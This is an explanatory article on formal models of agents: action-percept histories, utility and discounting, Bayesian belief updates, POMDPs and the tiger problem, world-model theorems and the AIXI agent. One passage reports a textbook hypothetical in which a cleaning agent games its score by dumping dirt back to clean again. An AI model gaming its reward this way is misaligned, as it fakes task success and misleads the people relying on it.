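# Formal models of agents with sensors, beliefs and fixed goals

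## What is an agent in a formal model?

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Thermostats, chess programs, dogs and companies all fit this definition. A formal agent model specifies mathematically what the agent receives through its sensors, how it turns that into beliefs, what it is trying to achieve and how it picks its actions. Researchers can then prove things about the agent, such as whether it will come to predict its world correctly, or whether it would keep its goal if it could rewrite its own code. Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to act from numerical rewards.

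### The loop of action and percept

Time runs in discrete steps. At each step $t$, the agent sends one action, $a_t$, to its environment, which then returns one percept, $e_t$, consisting of everything the agent's sensors deliver at that step. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and the data packets it sends over a network. Its percepts are camera images and other sensor readings, together with a reward from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. A robot's electronics run at fixed frequencies, so dividing its time into steps is less artificial than it looks.

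The model needs three definitions. The history before step $t$ is the full record of the exchange so far:

$$h_{<t} = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}$$

A policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a_t$ after the history $h_{<t}$. A deterministic policy always puts probability 1 on a single action, so it can be written as $\pi(h_{<t}) = a_t$. An environment $\mu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$ gives the probability of the next percept $e_t$ after that history and action. The probability of a whole history is the product of these probabilities, with one factor from the policy and one from the environment for every step.

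Both rules may depend on everything that has happened so far. Much of reinforcement learning works with a narrower class of environments, Markov decision processes, in which the probabilities of the next percept depend only on the latest observation and the current action. The general model doesn't have this restriction, so it covers worlds with hidden facts and with traps the agent can never escape. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same definitions of history and policy to current language-model agents, whose actions are mostly text.

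The definitions of agent and environment are symmetrical. An environment maps each history ending in an action to a probability distribution over observations, and an agent maps each history ending in an observation to a probability distribution over actions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out that swapping the action and observation symbols turns an environment into an agent. So far, nothing in the mathematics specifies which side has a goal.

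### Three steps of a very small agent

Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* describes a world small enough to write out in full. A vacuum cleaner moves between two squares, A and B. Each percept consists of the square the cleaner is in and whether that square is dirty. The actions are Left, Right and Suck. Sucking cleans the current square, clean squares stay clean, and a move into the outer wall leaves the cleaner where it was. The cleaner's only rule is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

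Suppose the agent starts in square A and both squares are dirty. Russell and Norvig let the agent look before it acts, so the run begins with the percept $e_0$ = (A, dirty).

| Step | Action | Percept | Clean squares afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suck | A, clean | 1 |
| 2 | Right | B, dirty | 1 |
| 3 | Suck | B, clean | 2 |

The history is the second and third columns, read row by row after the starting percept. The last column is a fact about the world that the cleaner cannot sense, because its sensor covers only one square. At step 4 the cleaner will move Left, and then it will keep moving back and forth between two clean squares forever.

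The world where B starts dirty and the world where B starts clean count as different environments because they give different percepts after the same actions. At the start, the cleaner cannot tell which one it is in.

### The agent function and the agent program

The cleaner's rule fits in three lines of code, but a full description of the behaviour it produces is far longer. Russell and Norvig call this behaviour the agent function, a table that lists every possible sequence of percepts and the action the agent takes after each one. The agent program is finite, runs on a physical device and produces those actions. With four possible percepts, the cleaner's table has 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 rows for sequences of up to three percepts, and about 1.4 million for sequences of up to ten. For chess, Russell and Norvig (1995), in the first edition of *Intelligent Agents*, put the table at about $35^{100}$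 entries, which is more than any physical agent could store.

A deterministic agent function is a policy in the sense above. Russell and Norvig's sequences contain only percepts, but this makes no difference for a deterministic agent, because its actions follow from the function and the percepts.

The program receives much less input than the function does, because it gets only one percept at a time. If its choice is to depend on earlier percepts, it has to store them. In the 1995 edition, Russell and Norvig sketch a skeleton for all such programs: update the memory with the new percept, choose the best action, then record in memory that the action was taken.

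Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Agents and Environments*, make the same distinction in different terms. Their "transduction" is a function from the agent's history to its next command, and a "controller" is an implementation of a transduction. Their example is a household agent that buys toilet paper. One of its rules is to order four dozen rolls when the stock is below five dozen and the price is under 90% of its average over the last 20 days. A controller that follows this rule exactly has to store 20 prices. A simpler controller stores only a running estimate of the average and updates it with each new price. It is easier to build, but its estimate gives more weight to recent prices, so it implements a slightly different function and on some days will order when the exact controller would not. The agent's behaviour therefore depends partly on its belief state, which is what the program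 retains of its history.

An agent that learns is not changing its policy in the formal sense, because a policy already specifies an action for every history, including those in which the agent has learned something. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) applies this to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps revising which action it ranks highest in each situation while following one fixed policy over histories. In that paper, self-modification means an action that replaces the policy or the utility function itself.

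### Utility, reward and discounting

So far no row of the table is better than any other. A utility function supplies the ranking. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the function $u$ gives every finite history a number between 0 and 1, and the utility of an endless history is a weighted sum of those numbers:

$$\tilde{u} = u(h_{1:1}) + \gamma\, u(h_{1:2}) + \gamma^2 u(h_{1:3}) + \dots$$

Here $h_{1:t}$ is the history up to and including step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

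Reinforcement learning is the special case in which each percept splits into an observation and a reward, $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, and the utility of a history is the last reward received. In the general form, utility can also depend on the agent's actions and on older percepts. Sutton and Barto claim in their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that the special case is enough. Their "reward hypothesis" is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. According to *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a preference over histories can be represented by a discounted reward function if it satisfies certain axioms, including one about how the preference treats delay. The hypothesis therefore holds for goals that satisfy these axioms, which a given goal may or may not do.

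A badly chosen score can reward the wrong behavior even in a world with two rooms. Russell and Norvig consider scoring the cleaner by the amount of dirt it removes. A rational cleaner could then raise its score by repeatedly tipping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. They recommend scoring the state of the floor instead, for instance with one point per clean square at each step.

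Discounting makes it possible to compare reward totals that would otherwise be infinite. Without it, an agent that collects one point at every step forever has the same infinite total as an agent that collects two. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first total becomes 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and the second becomes 20. Poole and Mackworth (2009) interpret the 0.9 as a 0.1 chance at each step that the agent leaves the game. The factor also sets how far ahead the agent effectively looks. By Leike's formula for this horizon, the first 44 steps carry 99% of the total weight when $\gamma = 0.9$. Leike adds that this way of discounting is consistent over time. The reward at step 500 has the same weight relative to the reward at step 501 whether the agent is planning at step 1 or at step 499, so the passage of time alone gives it no reason to abandon a plan.

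### The values V and Q

Two quantities connect the utility function to the choice of an action. $V^\pi(h)$ is the discounted utility that the agent expects after history $h$ if it follows policy $\pi$ from then on. $Q^\pi(ha)$ is what it expects if it takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Each is defined through the other:

$$Q^\pi(ha) = \mathbb{E}_e\left[u(hae) + \gamma V^\pi(hae)\right], \qquad V^\pi(h) = Q^\pi(h\,\pi(h))$$

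In the first equation, the value of an action is the utility of the next step plus the discounted value of the position it leads to, averaged over the percepts that might arrive ($\mathbb{E}_e$). In the second, the value of a position is the value of the action the policy picks there.

The cleaner makes this concrete. Let it earn one point per clean square at each step, let $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose it starts in A and knows that both squares are dirty. Its rule earns 1, then 1, then 2 at every later step. An endless run of 2s is worth 20, so

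$$V = 1 + 0.9 \times 1 + 0.81 \times 20 = 18.1$$

Now suppose that it first moves Right and only then goes back to its rule. It earns nothing at the first step and ends up in a dirty square with the other square dirty too, which is the starting position in mirror image. So $Q(\text{Right}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 18.1 = 16.29$, against $Q(\text{Suck}) = 18.1$, and sucking first is better. If the cleaner does not know the state of B and gives each possibility a probability of one half, the value of its rule is the average over the two environments. With B already clean the rule earns 2 from the first step, a total of 20, and the average is 19.05. (These points run from 0 to 2 and not from 0 to 1, but halving all of them would change no comparison.)

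After every history, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest achievable Q. Leike notes that such a policy exists for every environment if there are finitely many actions and percepts, the rewards have fixed bounds and the discount weights have a finite sum. The definition gives the agent unlimited time to compute, so an optimal policy may still be impractical to find.

### Bayes' rule

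The average over two environments depended on the cleaner's beliefs, and beliefs should move when percepts arrive. Bayes' rule is the standard way to move them. Write $w(\nu \mid h)$ for the probability that the agent gives to environment $\nu$ after history $h$. After a further action $a$ and percept $e$,

$$w(\nu \mid hae) = \frac{w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu(e \mid ha)}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu' \mid h)\,\nu'(e \mid ha)}$$

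The agent multiplies its belief in each environment by the probability of the percept in that environment, then rescales the beliefs so that they add up to 1.

For example, the cleaner might start with a probability of 0.5 that B is dirty and have a sensor that reports dirt in 90% of dirty squares and 20% of clean ones. A report of dirt in B would then raise that probability to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82.

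With a perfect sensor, the same report would have ruled out the clean world. In this form of the rule, only the percept counts as evidence. The action is treated as given, so the cleaner learns nothing about B from its choice to go there.

### Where the agent ends

These models separate an agent from its environment, and where to draw the line is partly a matter of choice. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. By that test, a robot's motors and sensors belong to its environment, and so does the mechanism that computes its reward, even if it is inside the robot's casing. The agent may know about things beyond this boundary, including exactly how its reward is computed, but it must not be able to set the reward at will, because the reward defines its task. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, observes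 that engineers can count a pre-processing step as part of either the agent or the environment, and that this choice changes the value functions for the same problem.

Wherever the boundary between agent and environment is drawn, the standard model lets the environment affect the agent only through percepts. Dirt on the floor can change what the cleaner's program receives, but nothing in either square can alter the program, slow it down or switch it off. Leike considers this accurate for an algorithm that plays chess or Go, but often false for agents in the real world, which are part of the environment and are computed by its physical processes.

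A dualistic agent is modeled as separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts in. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller, can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no clean input and output channels, and she is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold a full model of it. She can reason about and change herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

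The two descriptions can fit the same machine. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model an embedded agent as a small automaton inside a much larger computation, such as a patch of cells in Conway's Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid in which each cell's next colour depends on its eight neighbours. They prove that the automaton behaves exactly like a policy facing a separate, partly hidden environment, provided that its surroundings can affect its internal state only through its designated inputs. A real vacuum cleaner doesn't meet this condition, because a falling brick or a technician with a screwdriver can change its internal state without going through those inputs.

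## How does an agent turn percepts into beliefs?

A robot whose cameras produce 30 megabytes a second collects about 2.6 terabytes a day, far too much to search before every action. So it has to act on its belief state, the part of its history it has kept. *Agents and Environments* defines belief states broadly enough to include any information the agent has room to store.

This broad definition covers memories that few people would call beliefs. An agent that works through a fixed list of instructions needs only a pointer to the next line. A delivery robot may need to remember where it left a parcel when it went to look for a key. Other agents keep a table of how good each action is in each situation, or a probability for every state the world might be in. The definition gives no reason to prefer one of these to another. Determining which memory is enough requires a model of how the world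 produces percepts.

### The belief state of a POMDP

The usual model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The world has a state, and the next state depends only on the current one and the agent's action. The agent never sees the state directly, but gets an observation that may be wrong or ambiguous. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought together the operations-research work on this model for AI researchers. They write $T(s,a,s')$ for the probability that action $a$ takes the world from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $O(s',a,o)$ for the probability that the agent then observes $o$. The agent knows both functions.

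Its belief state $b$ gives a probability $b(s)$ to every state of the world. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum adds up the probabilities of all the ways the world could have reached $s'$, given the old belief. Multiplying the result by $O$ and rescaling it applies Bayes' rule, as before. Here, though, the agent knows the world's rules but is unsure of its state, which may have changed since the last percept.

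Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares, numbered from west to east. Square 3 holds a goal and the other three look identical. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent initially believes it is equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and doesn't see the goal, which makes it less likely that it started in square 2. Its belief over the four squares becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, still without seeing the goal, its belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74, so it is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, even though it received the same percept both times.

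A belief computed this way is a sufficient statistic for the history, meaning that the rest of the history adds nothing to the agent's predictions. The reason is the Markov assumption. Given the current state, what happens next does not depend on how the world got there, so the probability of any future percept is an average over states:

$$\Pr(\text{future} \mid h, \text{actions}) = \sum_s b(s)\,\Pr(\text{future} \mid s, \text{actions})$$

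The right-hand side depends on the history $h$ only through $b$. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore give every plan the same expected reward, and an agent that chooses actions using $b$ alone can do as well as one that uses the whole history. The agent can also discard each percept after using it, because updating the belief requires only the old belief, the last action and the new observation.

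An agent that remembers only its latest observation has to do the same thing in every place that looks the same, even when those places call for different actions. An agent that instead remembers only the most probable state cannot tell when it is lost, so it never stops to gather information, such as by reading a map.

The guarantee depends on $T$ and $O$ being correct. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that an agent planning over belief states seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. This is harmless when the model is correct, because the reward the agent expects given its beliefs is the true expected reward, but the two can differ when the model is wrong.

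### The tiger problem

The same paper introduced a small example that is now standard. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent earns 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the problem starts again.

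Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the tiger is on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the update reduces to weighing the sound. A sound from the left takes $p$ from 0.5 to

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85$$

and another one takes it to

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.85}{0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15} \approx 0.97$$

Opening the right-hand door has an expected payoff of $10p - 100(1-p)$, or $110p - 100$.

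| Sounds so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected payoff of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| Left, right | 0.50 | −45 |

If the agent has one action left, it should open the door only when $110p - 100$ is greater than −1, the value of listening. That requires a belief above 0.90. One sound makes the agent only 85% sure, which is too low, but two agreeing sounds are enough.

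With two actions left, the agent should listen whatever it believes. If it opened a door first, the tiger would move, the agent's belief would return to 0.5, and its best last action would be to listen. It does better to listen first and then open a door. The agent compares listening with opening a door on the same scale, taking into account listening's negative reward and its effect on the belief state. The model has no special category for information-gathering actions.

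Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy for an agent with an unlimited future and discounted rewards is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. Each sound multiplies the odds in favour of one side by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, so opposite sounds cancel and only the lead matters. An agent that starts at 0.5 can therefore use a counter with five values instead of storing probabilities. When hearing is only 65% accurate, the required lead rises to five. At a lead of four the belief is already 0.92, but listening once more loses few points compared with the 100 lost by opening the tiger's door.

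Finding such a rule takes most of the computation. A two-step plan consists of an action and a follow-up action for each of the two possible sounds. With three actions, there are 27 such plans, only five of which are best for some belief. The number of candidate plans grows exponentially with the number of possible observations, and there is no known limit on the size of the final controller in terms of the size of the problem.

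### Beliefs as sentences

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents follow everyday psychology more closely. A BDI program keeps separate stores for its beliefs about the world, its desires (the goals it still has to achieve) and its intentions (the steps it plans to take). *Agents and Environments* treats all three as contents of one belief state, since the agent has to remember them all.

The beliefs in such a program are typically a set of sentences, for instance "I left the parcel in room 103", "only I move parcels" and "the parcel is in room 103". A percept adds a sentence. If the robot opens room 103 and finds no parcel, the new sentence contradicts the old set. The robot has to drop the third sentence and one of the other two, but logic doesn't determine which. The designer must supply a ranking, such as trusting the robot's own records over its assumptions about other people. A POMDP uses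 probabilities instead, and each possible explanation becomes more or less probable depending on how likely an empty room would be if it were true.

Beliefs stored as sentences also have no degrees of confidence. A simple BDI agent facing the tiger would believe "the tiger is on the left" after one sound from the left and would believe the same sentence after two, although opening the right-hand door is a good bet only after the second sound. Kaelbling and colleagues raise this objection against planning programs in which every proposition is true, false or unknown. Someone who is fairly sure of the combination to a lock may reasonably try it before looking it up, but such programs cannot represent "fairly sure". The researchers consider these programs adequate only when the designer knows in advance what the agent will and won't know.

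The objection is weaker when somebody has already done the calculation. A set of sentences could easily hold the five-valued counter for the tiger problem ("I have heard the tiger twice more on the left than on the right"). Sentences also save space. The algorithms of 1998 needed a list of every state of the world, which for 20 independent yes-or-no facts meant about a million states. A BDI agent could record the same facts in 20 sentences.

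### Must a competent agent have a model of its world?

An agent that uses the tiger counter behaves optimally without storing $T$ or $O$, although deriving the counter required both. AI researchers have long disputed whether competence in general requires a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action with no explicit representation of the world. Part of the dispute is about terminology. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers apply the term "world model" to predictors of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and models that predict the agent's actions along with its observations.

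The best-known argument that a model is necessary comes from the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who claimed in the title of a 1970 paper that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their theorem is narrower than the title. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), it shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model because it maps states of the system to actions. But the policy may map every state to the same action, so a heater that is always on would count as a model of the weather. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) also note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex".

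Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement in which having a model means having beliefs that update. An observer chooses a set of acceptable situations, for example all those in which a thermostat's room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty collection of situations lies inside that set and the combined system of agent and environment never leaves the collection once in it. The observer then assigns each internal state of the agent the belief that the environment is in one of the states that occur with it in the collection. If the thermostat's switch is on only in situations where the room is below 22 °C, "on" stands for the belief that the room is below 22 °C. Virgo and colleagues show that these beliefs always change consistently with the agent's actions and percepts, except that the agent may forget things.

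This theorem holds for every good regulator in their deterministic setting, but it allows trivial models. A doorstop that keeps a door open has one internal state, so it has one belief, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose internal state changes with each clue. Good regulation alone doesn't distinguish the two, so showing that an agent has a substantial model requires a stronger condition.

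### What wide competence implies

Richens and colleagues require an agent to succeed at many different goals. Their environment has finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions. The agent observes the state fully and can get from any state to any other. Its policy is deterministic and takes a goal as an extra input. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a state and then taking a certain action there, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable.

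A researcher can work out the transition probabilities of such an agent's world from its choices alone. Suppose that a vacuum cleaner's Suck action works 70% of the time, in a flat where dirt keeps coming back. The researcher, who doesn't know this figure, gives the cleaner a goal it can meet in two ways. It can move Left first and then succeed at most $k$ times in its next ten attempts to clean square A, or move Right first and then succeed more than $k$ times in those ten attempts. The cleaner cannot affect its success rate, so it should choose the option that is more likely to succeed. For $k=6$, more than six successes has a probability of 0.65, so an optimal cleaner moves Right. For $k=7$, at most seven successes has a probability of 0.62, so it moves Left. The researcher can infer from this switch that the median is seven successes in ten, which gives an estimate of 0.7.

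A less than optimal agent may switch a little too early or too late, and Richens and colleagues bound the resulting error. If $p$ is a true transition probability and $\hat p$ the estimate,

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $p = 0.7$, $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.07. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$, which may achieve only a tenth of the best success rate, still reveals $p$ to within about 0.02 if it meets that standard on goals of depth 10,001. Relative to the probability being estimated, the bound is much looser for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the first agent's error could be 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore be widely competent without having a usable estimate of how likely a rare accident is.

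Richens and colleagues prove, however, that when an agent pursues only immediate results, even an optimal policy puts no useful bound on the probabilities of its actions' outcomes. To reach a state in one step, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to lead there.

The theorem shows that the policy determines a model of the world, but Richens and colleagues state that it does not show the agent using that model to plan. The goals in the proof are also close to questions about transition frequencies, so it is less surprising that success requires the answers. Richens and colleagues respond that the proof needs only a small set of simple goals, and that other sets would probably work too. How far the result applies to ordinary tasks depends on whether success at those tasks requires information about the same probabilities.

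### Agents that cannot see everything

Assuming full observation excludes the situations in which an agent needs belief states. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops this assumption and also allows randomised policies, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The bound is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two routes would always achieve at least half of the best success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. The result holds even in a world where every state produces the same percept. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the world's true states, so an agent can achieve one without finding out that it has. The agent has to know the probabilities for its opening choice, but it can then wander at random until the required attempts have happened, because the goals have no deadline.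 If the goals were about observations instead, an agent in such a world could be optimal without knowing anything about the states behind its percepts.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a result closer to the belief states of a POMDP. Its agent bets on future percepts and has to do well only on average. In the tiger problem, for example, the histories right-left-left-left and right-right-right-left both end with a sound from the left, but the belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.97 after the first and 0.03 after the second. Suppose the agent bets on whether most of the next hundred sounds will come from the left. An agent that remembers only the last sound has to bet the same way after both histories, so it averages 50%, while an agent with a full belief state gets 97%. Nayebi proves a general lower bound on this loss, which implies that an agent that does well on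 such bets must have a memory that separates histories calling for opposite confident predictions.

What the memory must contain depends on the bets. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must keep a distinction its goals never test. The recovered models can show what would follow if the agent took a certain action, but generally not what would have happened in the same instance had it acted differently.

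### Beliefs as a description

Virgo and colleagues hold that the thermostat's beliefs depend as much on the observer who attributes them as on the thermostat. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) develop this idea in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used "intentional stance" to mean explaining a thing's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it. McGregor and colleagues ask when such an attribution is consistent, and leave open whether the thing is "truly" an agent.

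Their observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of percepts. The observer looks for an imagined environment, with a success signal hidden from the system, in which those responses maximise the chance of succeeding at least once. If one exists, the observer may describe the system as believing that it lives in that environment and wanting that success. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one, and usually many different ones fit.

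If an attribution fits an agent now, an updated version fits after the next percept. The update conditions on both the percept and the agent not having succeeded yet, so it is not quite Bayes' rule. Suppose that, with probability 0.9, an agent has already succeeded and is in room X, and with probability 0.1, it has failed so far and is in room Y. Its sensors cannot tell the rooms apart. Success would take action A in X and action B in Y. An agent that wants to succeed at least once should choose B, since it has nothing left to gain in X. It acts as if it were certain of being in Y, even though it is probably in X, so the beliefs that its behaviour supports depend partly on its goal.

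The framework lets an observer attribute beliefs to any deterministic system, because the observer can always imagine an environment in which only that system's behaviour is optimal. In such an environment, the smallest deviation makes success permanently impossible. McGregor and colleagues list as a limitation that they cannot yet rank attributions by how useful or natural they are. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the real environment and the real goals. A random policy is optimal in some imagined world, but it fails at most tasks in the actual one, so it provides no evidence of a model.

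### Reading beliefs out of trained systems

Researchers can also look inside a trained neural network, usually by training a second, smaller model, called a probe, to predict some fact about the world from the network's internal activity. Richens and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which Kenneth Li and co-authors recovered the board positions of a game this way. A successful probe shows that the information is present. To test whether the network uses it, experimenters alter the internal representation and see whether the network's choices change as if the board itself had changed.

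A weakness of probes, which Richens and colleagues stress, is that someone has to tell them what to look for, so it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, the probe or the two together. Also, a board position is a state of the world, not a probability distribution over states or a model of how one state leads to the next.

Querying an agent's choices gives a more direct estimate of its probabilities. Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents trained in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption and makes its error bound uninformative. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth $n$. For partly hidden worlds, Nayebi proposes having the agent choose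 between a bet on a future percept and a lottery with a known chance of winning. The chance at which the agent switches to the lottery reveals its probability for the percept. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that always chooses correctly, the estimate is typically within 0.05 of that probability.

These methods infer what an agent knows only from its choices. If an agent knows its world well but plans badly, it will choose badly and these methods will underestimate its knowledge, though a probe might still detect that knowledge.

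## How would an agent act that began by considering every computable world?

The agent in the tiger problem knew the rules of its world and was unsure only of its state. An agent in an unfamiliar world doesn't know the rules either. It could start with a list of candidate worlds, but if the real one is missing, updating by Bayes' rule can't add it. In 2000 Marcus Hutter proposed an idealised agent, AIXI, whose list contains every world that a computer program could generate. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combines ordinary decision theory with a theory of prediction from the 1960s.

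### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff's theory concerns sequences of symbols and involves no actions. Take a universal computer $U$, one that can run any program, and feed it random bits from coin tosses. The prior probability of a sequence $x$ is the chance that the computer's output begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. A particular 3-bit program has probability 1/8, and a particular 100-bit program has probability $2^{-100}$. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) describes this as a union of two old principles. The sum includes every program that fits the data, as Epicurus advised for explanations, and its weights favour short programs, following Occam's preference for simple explanations.

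If a computable process generates the sequence, the predictions converge to that process's true probabilities. For a sequence without randomness, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program that prints it. The choice of computer, or equivalently of programming language, changes this limit only by a constant, because a translator from one language to another has a fixed length.

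### Two worlds and two levers

AIXI considers environments, which are programs that take in the agent's actions and return percepts. It gives each environment $\nu$ a prior weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of $\nu$.

A machine has two levers. Right always pays 62 cents. Left pays either a dollar or nothing, and the agent has two hypotheses about it. In the coin-flip world, which takes 3 bits to describe, Left pays a dollar half the time. In the jackpot world, which takes 5 bits, Left always pays a dollar. These lengths give the worlds weights of 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling. Left is therefore worth 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 60 cents, and an agent with only one pull should take Right.

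With two pulls, the agent can use what it learns from the first. Suppose it pulls Left and gets a dollar. This percept has probability 0.5 in the coin-flip world and 1 in the jackpot world, so the new weight of the coin-flip world is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1} = \frac{2}{3}$$

and the jackpot world has the other 1/3. Left is now worth 66.7 cents, so the agent should pull it again. If the first pull had paid nothing, that would have ruled out the jackpot world, and the agent should have switched to Right.

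| First pull | Expected from first pull | Expected from second pull | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 60 | 0.6 × 66.7 + 0.4 × 62 = 64.8 | 124.8 |
| Right | 62 | 62 | 124 |

The agent should start with Left. It gives up 2 cents on the first pull for information worth 2.8 cents on the second.

### The AIXI formula

AIXI makes the same calculation with its whole class of environments, $\mathcal{M}$. At step $t$, looking ahead to step $m$, it takes the action

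$$\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{m-t}r_m\Big)\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The term $\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$ is the probability that environment $\nu$ returns the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ if the agent's actions are $a_1$ to $a_m$. These include the percepts that AIXI has already received, so an environment that made them unlikely now has little weight, just as it would after updating by Bayes' rule. Adding up the weighted probabilities gives a single environment, the mixture $\xi$. The large bracket contains the discounted rewards from now until step $m$. Each sum then averages over the percepts that might arrive, and each maximum selects the best action given the percepts received by then. For an endless future, $m$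 goes to infinity.

The class $\mathcal{M}$ is slightly wider than "every computable world". It includes any environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, even if they add up to less than 1. The shortfall can be read as a chance that the world ends. The grain of truth condition, which requires the real environment to be in the class, is therefore a weak assumption, as *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out.

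*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the rewards with a utility function over histories. It shows that an optimal policy still exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future change the utility very little. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes a related agent that estimates its total reward over the next $H$ steps directly, without a model of its environment.

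### Actions are inputs

In the formula, AIXI predicts the percepts to the left of the double bar and treats the actions to the right as given. Leike and Hutter stress that an environment in this sense is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. Past actions enter the formula as AIXI's record of what it did, and future actions enter through the maximums. The formula assigns no probability to AIXI's actions.

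An action is therefore an intervention, $do(a)$. Like the vacuum cleaner, AIXI learns nothing about its world from the choice itself. The maximums also build in the assumption that AIXI will still exist at every later step and will choose the action it judges best, so the formula does not account for damage to its hardware. Variants that do predict their own actions, such as Self-AIXI, need a different formula.

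### What AIXI is certain to learn

Suppose AIXI follows its own policy $\pi$ in a true environment $\mu$ from its class. With probability 1, the reward it expects converges to the reward it should expect:

$$V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

This guarantee is on-policy, meaning it covers only the results of actions AIXI actually takes. If AIXI settles into pulling Right forever, it will predict the 62 cents perfectly, but it may stay wrong about Left.

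Its other well-known distinction is a maximal score on the intelligence measure that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. The measure takes the value that a policy achieves in each environment and adds these up with the prior weights:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_\nu^\pi$$

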